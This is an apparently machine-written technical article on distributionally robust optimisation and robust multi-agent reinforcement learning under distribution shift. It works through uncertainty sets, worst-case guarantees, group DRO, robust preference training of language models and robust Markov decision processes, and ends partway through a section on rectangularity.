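# Distributionally robust learning and adversarial training for multi-agent systems, and what they guarantee under distribution shift

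## Distribution shift when several agents act

Reinforcement learning trains software to make sequences of decisions. A program or robot controller, called an agent, takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Developers usually train the agent in a simulator or on recorded data, since trial and error on a real road or power grid would cost too much. They then use it in real conditions that differ from those in training, a difference called distribution shift. For example, the floor may be more slippery, the camera dirtier, or the other drivers less patient than the simulated ones.

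Two families of methods prepare agents for distribution shift. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) picks the decision with the best worst-case expected result over a stated set of distributions. Adversarial training exposes a model during training to inputs, disturbances or opponents that an attacker selects to make it fail. Most of the theory was developed for a single decision-maker. When several agents share an environment, each becomes part of the conditions the others face, and some of the theory's assumptions become much harder to meet.

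### Choosing for the average or for the worst case

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it in full generality as a map from everything the agent has seen and done so far to a probability for each possible next action, though many policies look only at the current state. The return is the sum of the rewards that the policy collects, with later rewards usually counting for less. Chance plays a part in what happens, so researchers compare policies by their expected return:

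$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The transition probabilities P give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The particular P used in training is the nominal model, which may be a physics simulator or a table of frequencies from old logs.

Suppose a delivery service has to choose between two policies, and only the weather matters.

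| | Dry day | Rainy day | Average with 5% rain | Average with 50% rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Policy Y | 7 | 6 | 6.95 | 6.5 |

The service trains in a place where it rains on 5% of days. Policy X averages 9.5 there and policy Y averages 6.95, so maximising the average selects X. The service then opens in a city where it rains on half of all days, and X averages 5 while Y averages 6.5. The policies are the same, and the original estimates were correct for the training climate. Y has the higher average wherever it rains on more than one day in three.

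Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe three ways of making such a choice. Stochastic programming assumes one known probability distribution and optimises the average, which here gives X. Robust optimisation ignores probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome. Here it compares 0 with 6 and selects Y, even if rain falls only once in ten years, which is why Kuhn and his co-authors describe the approach as potentially too conservative. DRO uses probabilities but does not assume that any one distribution is correct. The designer specifies a range of distributions, called the uncertainty set, and judges each policy by its average under the least favourable distribution in that set.

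With a range from 0 to 50% rain, X is worth 5 and Y 6.5, and DRO picks Y. With a range from 0 to 20%, X is worth 8 and Y 6.8, and it picks X. So the answer depends on a prior judgement about how far conditions might move. In symbols, with 𝒰 for the uncertainty set, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

The formula gives the policy whose lowest expected return across the environments in the set is highest. Papers that use losses instead of rewards minimize the maximum expected loss, hence the name "minimax". Grand-Clément describes the formula as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary, "Nature", responds with the worst available P. In the basic version, Nature chooses P once, before the process starts, and cannot change it later.

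If the shift never comes and the rain stays at 5%, a service that chose Y for protection gives up 2.55 a day. Kuhn and colleagues defend the criterion partly by pointing to ambiguity aversion, the common preference for known odds over unknown ones, and to maxmin expected utility, a branch of decision theory that formalises it. That explains why cautious designers like the rule, but whether the protection is worth 2.55 a day depends on how likely the bad climate is, which the designer does not know.

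### Games and equilibria

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) defines it by a set of states, an action set and a reward function for each agent, transition probabilities that depend on the agents' joint action, and a number of steps. An agent's value is its expected return when all agents follow a given joint policy.

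An agent's best policy in such a game depends on what the others do, so theorists look for equilibria rather than a single best policy. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose independently, and no agent can raise its own value by switching policies while the others keep theirs. *Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2025) illustrates the idea with two drivers at a crossing. Each cell lists the row driver's payoff first and the column driver's second.

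| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Go** | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other stops, and the one who stops gets 0. In the third, each driver stops with probability 100/101 and goes otherwise. Both drivers then average 0 and crash about once in ten thousand meetings.

A traffic light does better by showing green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver getting green half the time and averaging 0.5. This pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that no agent acting alone can gain by deciding to ignore its recommendation before seeing it. A driver who decides in advance always to stop gets 0, and one who decides always to go averages −49.5. The pattern is not a Nash equilibrium, because two drivers who randomise independently cannot reproduce it.

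The definition compares obeying the signal only with actions chosen before hearing it, so obeying need not be the best choice afterwards, as it is at the crossing. Roth gives a game with three actions, A, B and C, in which the signal tells both players to play the same action, and each action is chosen with probability one third. Matching on A or B gives each player 1, and matching on C gives each −1.1. Following the signal averages 0.3, and no fixed action chosen in advance averages more than 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet a player who hears "C" knows that obeying will lose 1.1, while playing A would give 0. A coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore guaranteed to be stable only among agents that commit to the signal and cannot back out.

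Equilibria can also be fragile. In the equilibrium where the row driver goes because the column driver stops, the row driver receives 1. If the column driver instead goes with probability q, the row driver's expected payoff is 1 − 101q, which is negative when q exceeds 1/101. If the column driver errs 2% of the time, the row driver loses 1.02 on average.

### Four things that can shift

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) criticizes loose use of the term "distribution shift" and reserves it for a change in at least one of the mechanisms that generate each step of experience. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep producing new scenes without causing a shift. A shift occurs if they begin to move at random, because the rule has changed. For groups of agents, four kinds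 of change matter most.

The dynamics can change, so that the same state and actions lead to a different next state. For example, warehouse robots that learned on dry concrete skid when the floor is wet. In a game, even a very small change in the dynamics can lead to a very different outcome. Shi and her co-authors construct a game between a fisherman and the officers who police illegal fishing. The state counts the fisherman's punishments, and he loses his licence at the hundredth. They compare two cities whose environments differ in one parameter, which is 0.049 in one and 0.051 in the other. The equilibrium from one city ends with no punishments, while the equilibrium from the other ends with a revoked licence. They built the example to show that this can happen, so it is not evidence of how often it does.

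Observations can change while the world stays the same, as when fog settles on the cameras of a drone fleet. Such a change can be hard to detect from the observations alone. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but someone has mirrored its camera, so it still sees "left" in 70% of starts. Anyone monitoring only the images would notice nothing wrong until the agent moved.

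Distribution shift can occur when the other agents behave differently than they did in training, as when a driving policy trained among courteous drivers meets pushy ones. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes this problem in a training method where agents practise against specially trained manipulators but are evaluated with ordinary partners. The change of partner alone can put a policy in situations it hasn't learned to handle. The paper's remedy is to include some practice with the ordinary partners in the training data.

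From one agent's seat this looks like a change in dynamics. If the others follow the joint policy π₋ᵢ, agent i effectively faces the transition probabilities

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, aᵢ the agent's own action and a₋ᵢ the actions of everyone else. A new π₋ᵢ gives a new Pᵢ even when P is untouched. The resemblance tempts people to handle both with the same tools. But other agents have aims of their own, and may respond to what agent i does.

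Finally, the agents' own policies can change the environment. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a leader whose new policy prompts its followers to change theirs, so the leader now acts in a different environment from the one it planned for. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, study this with several learners at once, where deployed policies alter both rewards and dynamics. Ordinary learning also leads an agent into unfamiliar states, but the rewards and dynamics stay fixed. When they respond to the policy, deploying a policy based on the nominal model makes that model out of date.

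Rewards, motors and timing can shift too, and protection against one change may not carry over to another. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on 220 perturbed versions of control tasks such as locomotion and navigation. The robust group scored higher at every level of severity, on a scale where 0 and 100 mark fixed reference returns for each task. Its lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest shifts to 5.1 under the most severe, and both groups' scores fell. A method that randomises the simulator's physics did best when the dynamics changed, while one that trains against an adversary corrupting its observations did best when observations or actions changed. When several shifts were combined, the strongest online method and the strongest offline method each fell below half of its undisturbed score. Each task has a single controller,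 so the results don't show how these methods handle changing partners or shifts that agents cause themselves.

### What a worst-case guarantee rests on

A certificate is a proved lower bound on a policy's return across the uncertainty set. If the true environment belongs to the set, the policy's return there cannot be lower than its lowest return in the set. The difficulty lies in the argument's four premises.

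The guarantee applies only if the conditions of use lie inside the set. Suppose the delivery service had allowed for up to 30% rain. X is then worth at least 7 and Y at least 6.7, so DRO picks X with a guarantee of 7. In the city with 50% rain, X averages 5, and the guarantee doesn't apply because 50% is outside the set. When designers build the set from data, they can only say that it probably contains the true model, so the guarantee is also probabilistic. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) states that if the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − β, then with at least that probability the policy does no worse than its computed value from any starting state.

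Someone must also have found the worst case or bounded it from below. A search that stops early can overestimate the worst-case return and make a policy look safer than it is. For example, an attacker that may choose any rate of rain up to 50%, but tries nothing above 20%, would find a worst case of 8 for X when the true figure is 5. Designers cannot always complete the search. Grand-Clément gives a proof that, for general uncertainty sets, even checking whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. The agent in the proof has only one action, so the difficulty comes entirely from finding the worst case, which is as hard as deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. Restricting the shape of the uncertainty set can make the calculation manageable.

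Designers usually build the uncertainty set around an estimated nominal model, so that estimate has to be good enough. More data helps only if it comes from the right distribution. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) bounds the loss from training on a proxy whose random disturbances follow a different distribution from the real ones. One part of that bound depends neither on the number of samples nor on the size of the uncertainty set, and it vanishes only when the two distributions are identical. The same concern applies to much of the theory for games. For instance, *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) assumes a sampler that draws only from the nominal environment. If that environment is a simulator, extra runs improve the estimate of the simulator but don't reduce its mismatch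 with the real system.

The other agents must also behave as the analysis assumes. Under an equilibrium guarantee, an agent's policy is its best response as long as the others keep to their policies. Testing each agent separately cannot establish that they will. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of autonomous systems built on language models, warns that agents that look safe individually may produce an unsafe result when their decisions interact. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, add that uncertainty about other agents is different in kind from uncertainty about the weather, because an agent that changes its own behaviour also changes what the others do.

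The margin for error can be thin when two controllers share the task of keeping one quantity near zero. Suppose the quantity grows by 5% a step without control. Under the Nash policies it shrinks by about 2% a step for most of the horizon, so the two controllers together remove about 7% of its uncontrolled size at each step. If one contributed three percentage points less than expected and the other did not adjust, the quantity would grow by 1% a step. After a hundred steps it would be about 2.7 times its starting size, compared with 13% of its starting size under the planned policies.

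## Uncertainty sets and what distributionally robust optimisation proves

The delivery service's choice between X and Y depended on how much extra rain it allowed for. To use DRO, a designer has to define which distributions are close enough to the training conditions to guard against, and then find the worst of them. The theory is simplest for a single decision made once. Write x for the decision, z for the uncertain outcome (such as the day's weather) and ℓ(x, z) for the resulting loss. DRO then solves

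$$\min_{x}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(x,z)\big],$$

which is the earlier objective with losses in place of returns.

Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that does best under the worst distribution with those two values. Later work defined sets of distributions using other summary statistics. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so these sets always include implausible ones, even when the seller has plenty of data that would rule them out. From 2013 on, researchers turned to balls, which contain every distribution within a distance r of a nominal one. When r = 0, the ball contains only the nominal distribution, and DRO becomes ordinary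 averaging.

### Three measures of distance

Total variation distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. In the training city it rains on 5% of days, so a total variation ball of radius r allows rain on up to 5% + r of days. Policy X earns 10 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, so its worst-case average is 9.5 − 10r. Policy Y earns 7 on dry days and 6 on wet ones, so its worst-case average is 6.95 − r. The two are equal at r ≈ 0.28, so DRO picks X for smaller radii and Y for larger ones.

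Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratio:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{z}Q(z)\log\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}.$$

On this scale the service switches to Y at a radius of about 0.40, the divergence between 5% and 33% rain. If the records contained no rain, any Q with some rain would have infinite divergence, because calculating it involves dividing by zero. A KL ball of any radius around the records would then contain only the dry climate, and X would always look safe. By contrast, a total variation ball of radius 0.3 around the same records allows up to 30% rain.

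The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far probability moves. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The table compares the three measures for a service whose records show 99% of trips on time and 1% an hour late.

| Change in the delays | Total variation | KL | Wasserstein (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour-long delays rise from 1% to 2% of trips | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.6 |
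| 1% of trips, previously on time, are 50 minutes late | 0.01 | infinite | 0.5 |
| 10% of trips, previously on time, are 5 minutes late | 0.1 | infinite | 0.5 |
| Every trip takes half a minute longer | 1 | infinite | 0.5 |

A KL ball suits a designer who expects known events to become more or less frequent. A total variation ball also covers rare events of any kind, including new ones, but a tiny change to every trip puts the new distribution at the maximum distance of 1. A Wasserstein ball covers small changes to everything and large changes to a few cases, provided there is a sensible measure of distance between outcomes.

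The difference matters most when the uncertain quantity is continuous. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that a KL ball around a finite sample then cannot contain the true distribution. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, attribute a similar weakness to total variation. A total variation ball allows unseen outcomes, but the empirical distribution is always at distance 1 from a continuous distribution, however large the sample. Any ball of radius less than 1 around the empirical distribution therefore excludes the true one.

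### How duality finds the worst case

A ball contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can check them one by one. Duality turns the search into a problem with far fewer unknowns. For a Wasserstein ball around a nominal distribution P, and with the decision held fixed,

$$\max_{Q:\,W(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(z)]\;=\;\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma r+\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{z'}\big(\ell(z')-\gamma\,d(z,z')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

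Here d is the distance between outcomes and γ is the penalty per unit of distance. The adversary may replace each recorded outcome z with another, z′, and the inner maximum is the highest loss it can reach after subtracting the penalty for that move. The average distance moved cannot exceed r, so the average penalty is at most γr, and adding γr back gives an upper bound on the worst case. This bound holds for every nonnegative γ, and under mild conditions the smallest such bound is exact. With N recorded outcomes, the designer needs to find one number, γ, and carry out N separate searches, one for each outcome.

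The formula also gives a simple limit on the damage. Suppose the loss never changes by more than L per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity with constant L. At a price of γ = L, no move gains more than it costs, so the inner maximum is just the original loss ℓ(z). The worst-case expected loss is then at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(z)]+L\,r.$$

If each minute of delay costs the service £2, a Wasserstein ball with a radius of half a minute adds at most £1 to the expected cost of a trip.

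Losses without such a limit can have an infinite worst case. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which the loss is the square of the outcome. If every recorded trip was on time, the adversary can use up the whole radius r by moving a probability of r/T to a delay of T minutes. The expected loss is then (r/T) × T² = rT, which for any radius above zero grows without bound as T increases. A fixed penalty for being late causes a different problem, because the adversary can trigger the full penalty on every trip by making each one a fraction of a second late.

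The dual formula still requires inner searches. Earlier methods for Wasserstein balls relied on global optimisation, which was slow and could miss the worst case. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that when the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions, the problem becomes a finite convex program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. Neural networks rarely have losses of this form, so developers approximate the inner search, which leads to adversarial training.

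### A guarantee from a finite sample

Suppose a designer has N recorded outcomes, draws a Wasserstein ball around them and solves the DRO problem. The solution is a decision and its worst-case expected loss, which serves as the certificate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that, if the radius is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the data, the decision's true expected loss is no higher than the certificate. This is because the ball then contains the true distribution with at least that probability, and the certificate holds whenever it does.

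The theorem assumes that the records are independent draws from the distribution under which the decision will be used. Readings taken a second apart on the same robot are not independent, and records from one city are not draws from another city's distribution. The theorem also assumes that the distribution stays the same once the decision is in use. If the distribution changes in response to the decision, the designer needs an uncertainty set that depends on the policy.

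Extreme outcomes must also be rare enough that the average of exp(‖z‖ᵃ) is finite for some a > 1, where ‖z‖ is the size of the outcome. Any bounded quantity meets this condition. Quantities with heavier tails, such as some financial losses, can violate it, and then even the ordinary sample average of the losses may not converge to the true value.

The decision doesn't have to be exactly optimal, but the designer still needs a proved upper bound on its worst-case loss.

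The last premise concerns the radius. For large samples, it must be at least

$$r_N=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,N}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)},$$

where m is the number of uncertain quantities and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and on the tails. (The case m = 2 needs a slightly different expression.) With one uncertain quantity, halving the radius takes four times as much data. With ten it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much. This is the curse of dimensionality, and it makes the formula close to useless for high-dimensional data such as images.

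Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe the formula as too cautious in practice. The known constants make the ball larger than necessary, and the certificate can hold even when the true distribution lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, testing candidate radii on data held back from the optimisation, but their proof does not cover a smaller radius chosen this way.

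Other researchers have weakened the requirements to get guarantees that need less data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. For linear models, a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N is enough. Another approach requires only that the ball contain a distribution with the same best decision as the true distribution.

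### A radius large enough for a real shift

As N grows, the radius in the theorem shrinks to zero, and the robust decision approaches the one ordinary averaging would give. This is sensible if the only danger is an unrepresentative sample. Li and colleagues conclude that most existing DRO guarantees work this way, and so protect against overfitting rather than a change in conditions.

The two purposes can require very different radii, as the weather example shows. If the service has 10,000 independent days of records from its first city, it knows the rate of rain there to within about half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. A radius of 0.005 is enough to cover that error, and with it DRO picks X. The second city, where it rains on half of all days, is at a distance of 0.45. More records from the first city would make the radius even smaller, but they contain no information about where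 the service will expand next.

Li and colleagues analyse what happens when the radius does have to cover a shift. They measure a decision's excess loss in the new conditions, meaning its loss above that of the best possible decision there, and prove a bound of the form

$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\;L\cdot\min_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}W(Q,P_{\text{new}})\;+\;C(r)\;+\;\text{terms that do not depend on } r.$$

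The first term depends on the gap between the ball and the new distribution, and it falls to zero once the ball is large enough to contain that distribution. The second term, C(r), is the loss added by caution, and it rises with the radius. Ordinary training has no such term, but its first term contains the whole distance between the old and new distributions. These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for DRO does not prove that its decision will do better in a particular case. They do show why a designer cannot choose an enormous radius just to be safe.

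The designer would need to know something about the shift to find the best radius. Li and colleagues note that learning reliably under arbitrary, unknown shifts is generally impossible, and study two kinds of partial knowledge. DRO is the natural choice when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because the size can serve as the radius. An alternative called robust satisficing can give a tighter bound if the designer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size.

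In robust satisficing, the designer sets a target instead of a radius. The method chooses the decision whose performance falls below the target most slowly as conditions move away from the training data. Suppose the delivery service sets a target of 6.9 and measures distance by total variation. The shortfall stays within k times the distance in every climate if k is at least about 7.3 for X and about 0.95 for Y, so the method chooses Y. With a target of 9, Y misses the target even in the training climate, so the method chooses X. The service doesn't have to guess how far the weather might move, but the choice depends on the target. In a stock-ordering problem with rising demand, Li and colleagues found that robust satisficing had lower costs than DRO when early orders were cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive,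 and DRO had lower costs when the planner overestimated the rise.

Some recent methods set the radius by testing. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) solves the problem at a range of radii and checks how often each certificate holds on fixed batches of test data. The range does not shrink as the sample grows, so the radius can stay large if the model is persistently wrong. Papagoudis and Boskos also tune their sets to cover a chosen share of cases from a given class of distributions. Both methods need test cases that resemble the conditions of use. A service that tests only on weather from its first city will again get a small radius.

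### The objection that DRO is too cautious

Optimising over a large ball can mean guarding against distributions that nobody expects to occur. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, point out that the worst distribution in many popular uncertainty sets puts all its probability on a few outcomes. In Scarf's newsvendor problem, the worst distribution allows only two levels of demand. Real demand rarely behaves this way, so the seller gives up profit to guard against an unlikely case.

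Their remedy is to minimise a weighted average of the two criteria:

$$(1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(x,z)]+\theta\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x,z)],\qquad 0\le\theta\le 1.$$

At θ = 0 the designer trusts the data completely, and at θ = 1 the problem is ordinary DRO. For the delivery service, a ball that allows up to 50% rain gives X a score of 9.5 − 4.5θ and Y a score of 6.95 − 0.45θ, so the choice switches from X to Y at θ ≈ 0.63. Setting θ to that value has the same effect as shrinking the radius from 0.45 to 0.28, so in this example the blend is another way of setting the radius. It may be easier to explain to a manager, but the manager still needs another way to choose θ.

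Papagoudis and Boskos change the shape of the set instead. An ordinary Wasserstein ball has one budget for the whole range of outcomes, and the adversary can use all of it in one place. For instance, if the service allows for an average of half a minute's extra delay across the city, the adversary may put all of the delay on trips over a single bridge. Papagoudis and Boskos rule out such lopsided cases by dividing the outcomes into regions, each with its own budget. In simulations, their sets could lead to better decisions than ordinary Wasserstein balls. They have not yet proved a finite-sample guarantee for these sets, so the certificate described above doesn't apply to them.

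### Worst case over named groups

Designers sometimes know which part of the distribution is likely to change. In group DRO, they divide the training data into named groups and guard against any change in the groups' proportions. The worst mixture always puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the objective becomes

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(x,z)\big],$$

where P_g is the distribution within group g. This needs no radius, but it protects only against changes in the mix of those groups. A change inside a group is outside the set.

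*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on data with misleading patterns. In one image set, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network can score well on average by relying partly on the background, but fail on the rare combinations.

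At first, group DRO made little difference on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to fit every training example almost perfectly, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO, which minimises the worst group's training loss, had little left to improve. The networks still failed on new examples from the rare groups because they had fitted the training examples without learning a pattern that generalised. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or penalised large weights, the networks no longer fitted every training example, and group DRO could trade some accuracy on the common groups for accuracy on the rare ones.

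| Task | Ordinary training: worst group (average) | Group DRO: worst group (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 60.0% (97.3%) | 86.0% (93.2%) |
| Hair colour in celebrity photos | 41.1% (94.8%) | 88.3% (91.8%) |
| Whether two sentences contradict each other | 66.0% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

The table shows each method's test accuracy under the tested training regime that gave it the highest worst-group accuracy. This is fairer than holding the regime fixed, because early stopping alone cut ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on the bird images to 6.7%. Group DRO still raises worst-group accuracy by 12 to 47 percentage points and lowers average accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

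Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) raise a deeper objection to DRO for classification in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They prove that for f-divergence balls, a family that includes KL balls, worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error, as long as the worst-case error rate stays below 100%. The classifier with the lowest worst-case error is therefore the one with the lowest ordinary error. In these balls, the adversary may reweight individual training examples freely. Every misclassified example counts as one error, so the adversary shifts weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. For example, if two classifiers have error rates of 5% and 8% and the adversary can shift 10% of the probability, their worst-case error rates are 15% and 18%.

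Developers usually train on a smoother loss than the error rate, but the problem remains. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, the robust problem has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. For models of limited flexibility with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues show that robust training corresponds to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

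Their argument requires all errors to be equally bad and the adversary to be free to reweight each example separately. Errors in the delivery example are not equally bad, because X loses ten points in rain and Y only one. Their ranking therefore changes with the radius. Group DRO prevents separate reweighting, because all examples in a group must rise or fall in weight together. Hu and colleagues propose the same remedy, with groups that the user defines from knowledge of the likely shift. On the Adult dataset, ordinary training and unrestricted DRO both had a worst-case error of 30.4% when the class proportions could change. Grouped weights reduced this to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On satellite images, however, grouping left the worst-case error almost unchanged and raised the ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2%.

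### Robust preference training of language models

Much of the recent work applies these ideas to language models. Developers show people, or a model in their place, two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on these pairs to make the preferred responses more likely. The finished model's users may have different preferences from the people who supplied the comparisons. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a direct parallel between this problem and robust control, where the designer guards against shifts in the dynamics instead of shifts in the preference data.

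Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, separate three changes that earlier methods had mostly lumped together or treated one at a time. The mix of user groups may change, the prompts within a group may change, and people may disagree with the recorded preferences. Each has its own radius. For the recorded preferences, a radius r lets the adversary reverse up to a share r of the labels. In DPO, a quantity called the margin, m, measures how strongly the model favours the preferred response compared with a reference model. The ordinary loss always falls as m rises, so training pushes towards complete confidence. Reversing a label adds exactly m to the loss, and the worst case is therefore

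$$\log(1+e^{-m})+r\max(m,0).$$

For r below one half, this loss is lowest at m = log((1 − r)/r), where the model's implied confidence in the recorded preference is 1 − r. If 5% of the labels might be wrong, training pushes the model towards 95% confidence.

Wu, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, use a total variation set for rankings of several responses. A list of K responses has K! possible orders, or 120 for five responses, but the worst one can be found by sorting the responses from the model's lowest current score to its highest. They report that their robust correction improved performance with noisy labels and largely preserved it with clean ones.

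The gains are modest so far, and they depend on the choice of set. Jian and Yang tested models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters on a benchmark of emotional texts, changing the groups, prompts and preferences together. With the smaller model, ordinary DPO predicted 82.6% of preferences correctly on average and 76.4% in the worst group, while TPO reached 85.3% and 79.9%. An earlier method with a single Wasserstein ball around all the preference data also beat DPO on this model. With the larger model, that method's worst-group accuracy was 81.2%, below DPO's 82.6%. TPO had the highest average accuracy on both models, but Jian and Yang built the test shifts from the same three kinds of change that the method's uncertainty sets cover, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) lists excess caution and extra computation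 as common limits of earlier robust methods, and applies KL and related sets to short spans of text instead.

The trained models don't have certificates of the kind described above. To save computing time, Jian and Yang fix the penalty γ instead of optimising it, limit how far each prompt may move, and search for the worst change with a few gradient steps. A fixed γ would still give a valid upper bound if the search were guaranteed to find the maximum, but this limited search can miss it.

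Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, instead prove a bound on the distance between the model parameters learned from n samples and those that robust training would find with unlimited data from the same nominal distribution. The squared distance shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features, which matches the rate for non-robust training. They also identify a gap in earlier proofs, which established a bound for one fixed set of parameters and then applied it to parameters chosen using the data. Their theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the model has a matching simple form, and that the sampled responses vary in every feature under every distribution in the uncertainty set. It takes the radius of that set as given, so it does not establish whether the set includes the preferences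 of the people who will use the model.

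## Equilibria of games whose dynamics are uncertain

In DRO for a single decision, the designer chooses once and the adversary responds with one distribution. An agent in a Markov game chooses many times, and each choice affects the states it faces later, so its worst case must cover a sequence of transitions. Researchers first solved this problem for one agent and then extended the solution to games.

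### Worst cases over many steps

A robust Markov decision process is a single-agent decision problem with uncertain transition probabilities. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, as *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) recounts, but the standard theory dates from the early 2000s. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) worried that the best policy can depend heavily on transition probabilities, which designers often estimate poorly. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, gave each pair of state s and action a its own uncertainty set 𝒰(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state.

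Without uncertainty, dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards. It first computes what each state is worth at the last step, uses those values to compare actions at the step before, and continues to the start. The robust version adds a minimum at each step:

$$V_h(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big\}.$$

This is the robust Bellman equation, where V_h(s) is the highest expected return the agent can guarantee from state s at step h onwards, whichever allowed environment it is in.

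Suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut that leads to one of three states: an on-time delivery worth 10, a late one worth 4, or a breakdown worth 0. The nominal probabilities are 80%, 15% and 5%, so the shortcut is worth 8.6 on average. In a total variation ball of radius 0.1, the adversary does the most harm by moving ten percentage points from the best state to the worst, which lowers the value to 7.6. If the robot also has a slower route that is nominally certain to be worth 8, it now prefers that route, provided the designer gives it a radius of zero. With a radius of 0.1, the slower route could also end in a breakdown 10% of the time, and its value would fall to 7.2, below the shortcut's 7.6.

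The extra minimum need not add much computing time. Iyengar timed both versions on random problems with ten actions. With 500 states, the ordinary method took about 4.7 seconds and the robust one about 8.8. With 2,000 states, they took 136 and 650 seconds. Both methods needed about 150 rounds of updating, so the difference came from searching for the worst distribution in each round. Iyengar also proved that the agent loses nothing by using a policy that never randomises and depends only on the current state and step.

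### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation replaces one search over complete environments with a separate search for each state and action. This replacement is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the distribution for each state-action pair without limiting its choices for the others. The set of environments is then the product of the individual sets 𝒰(s, a), as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

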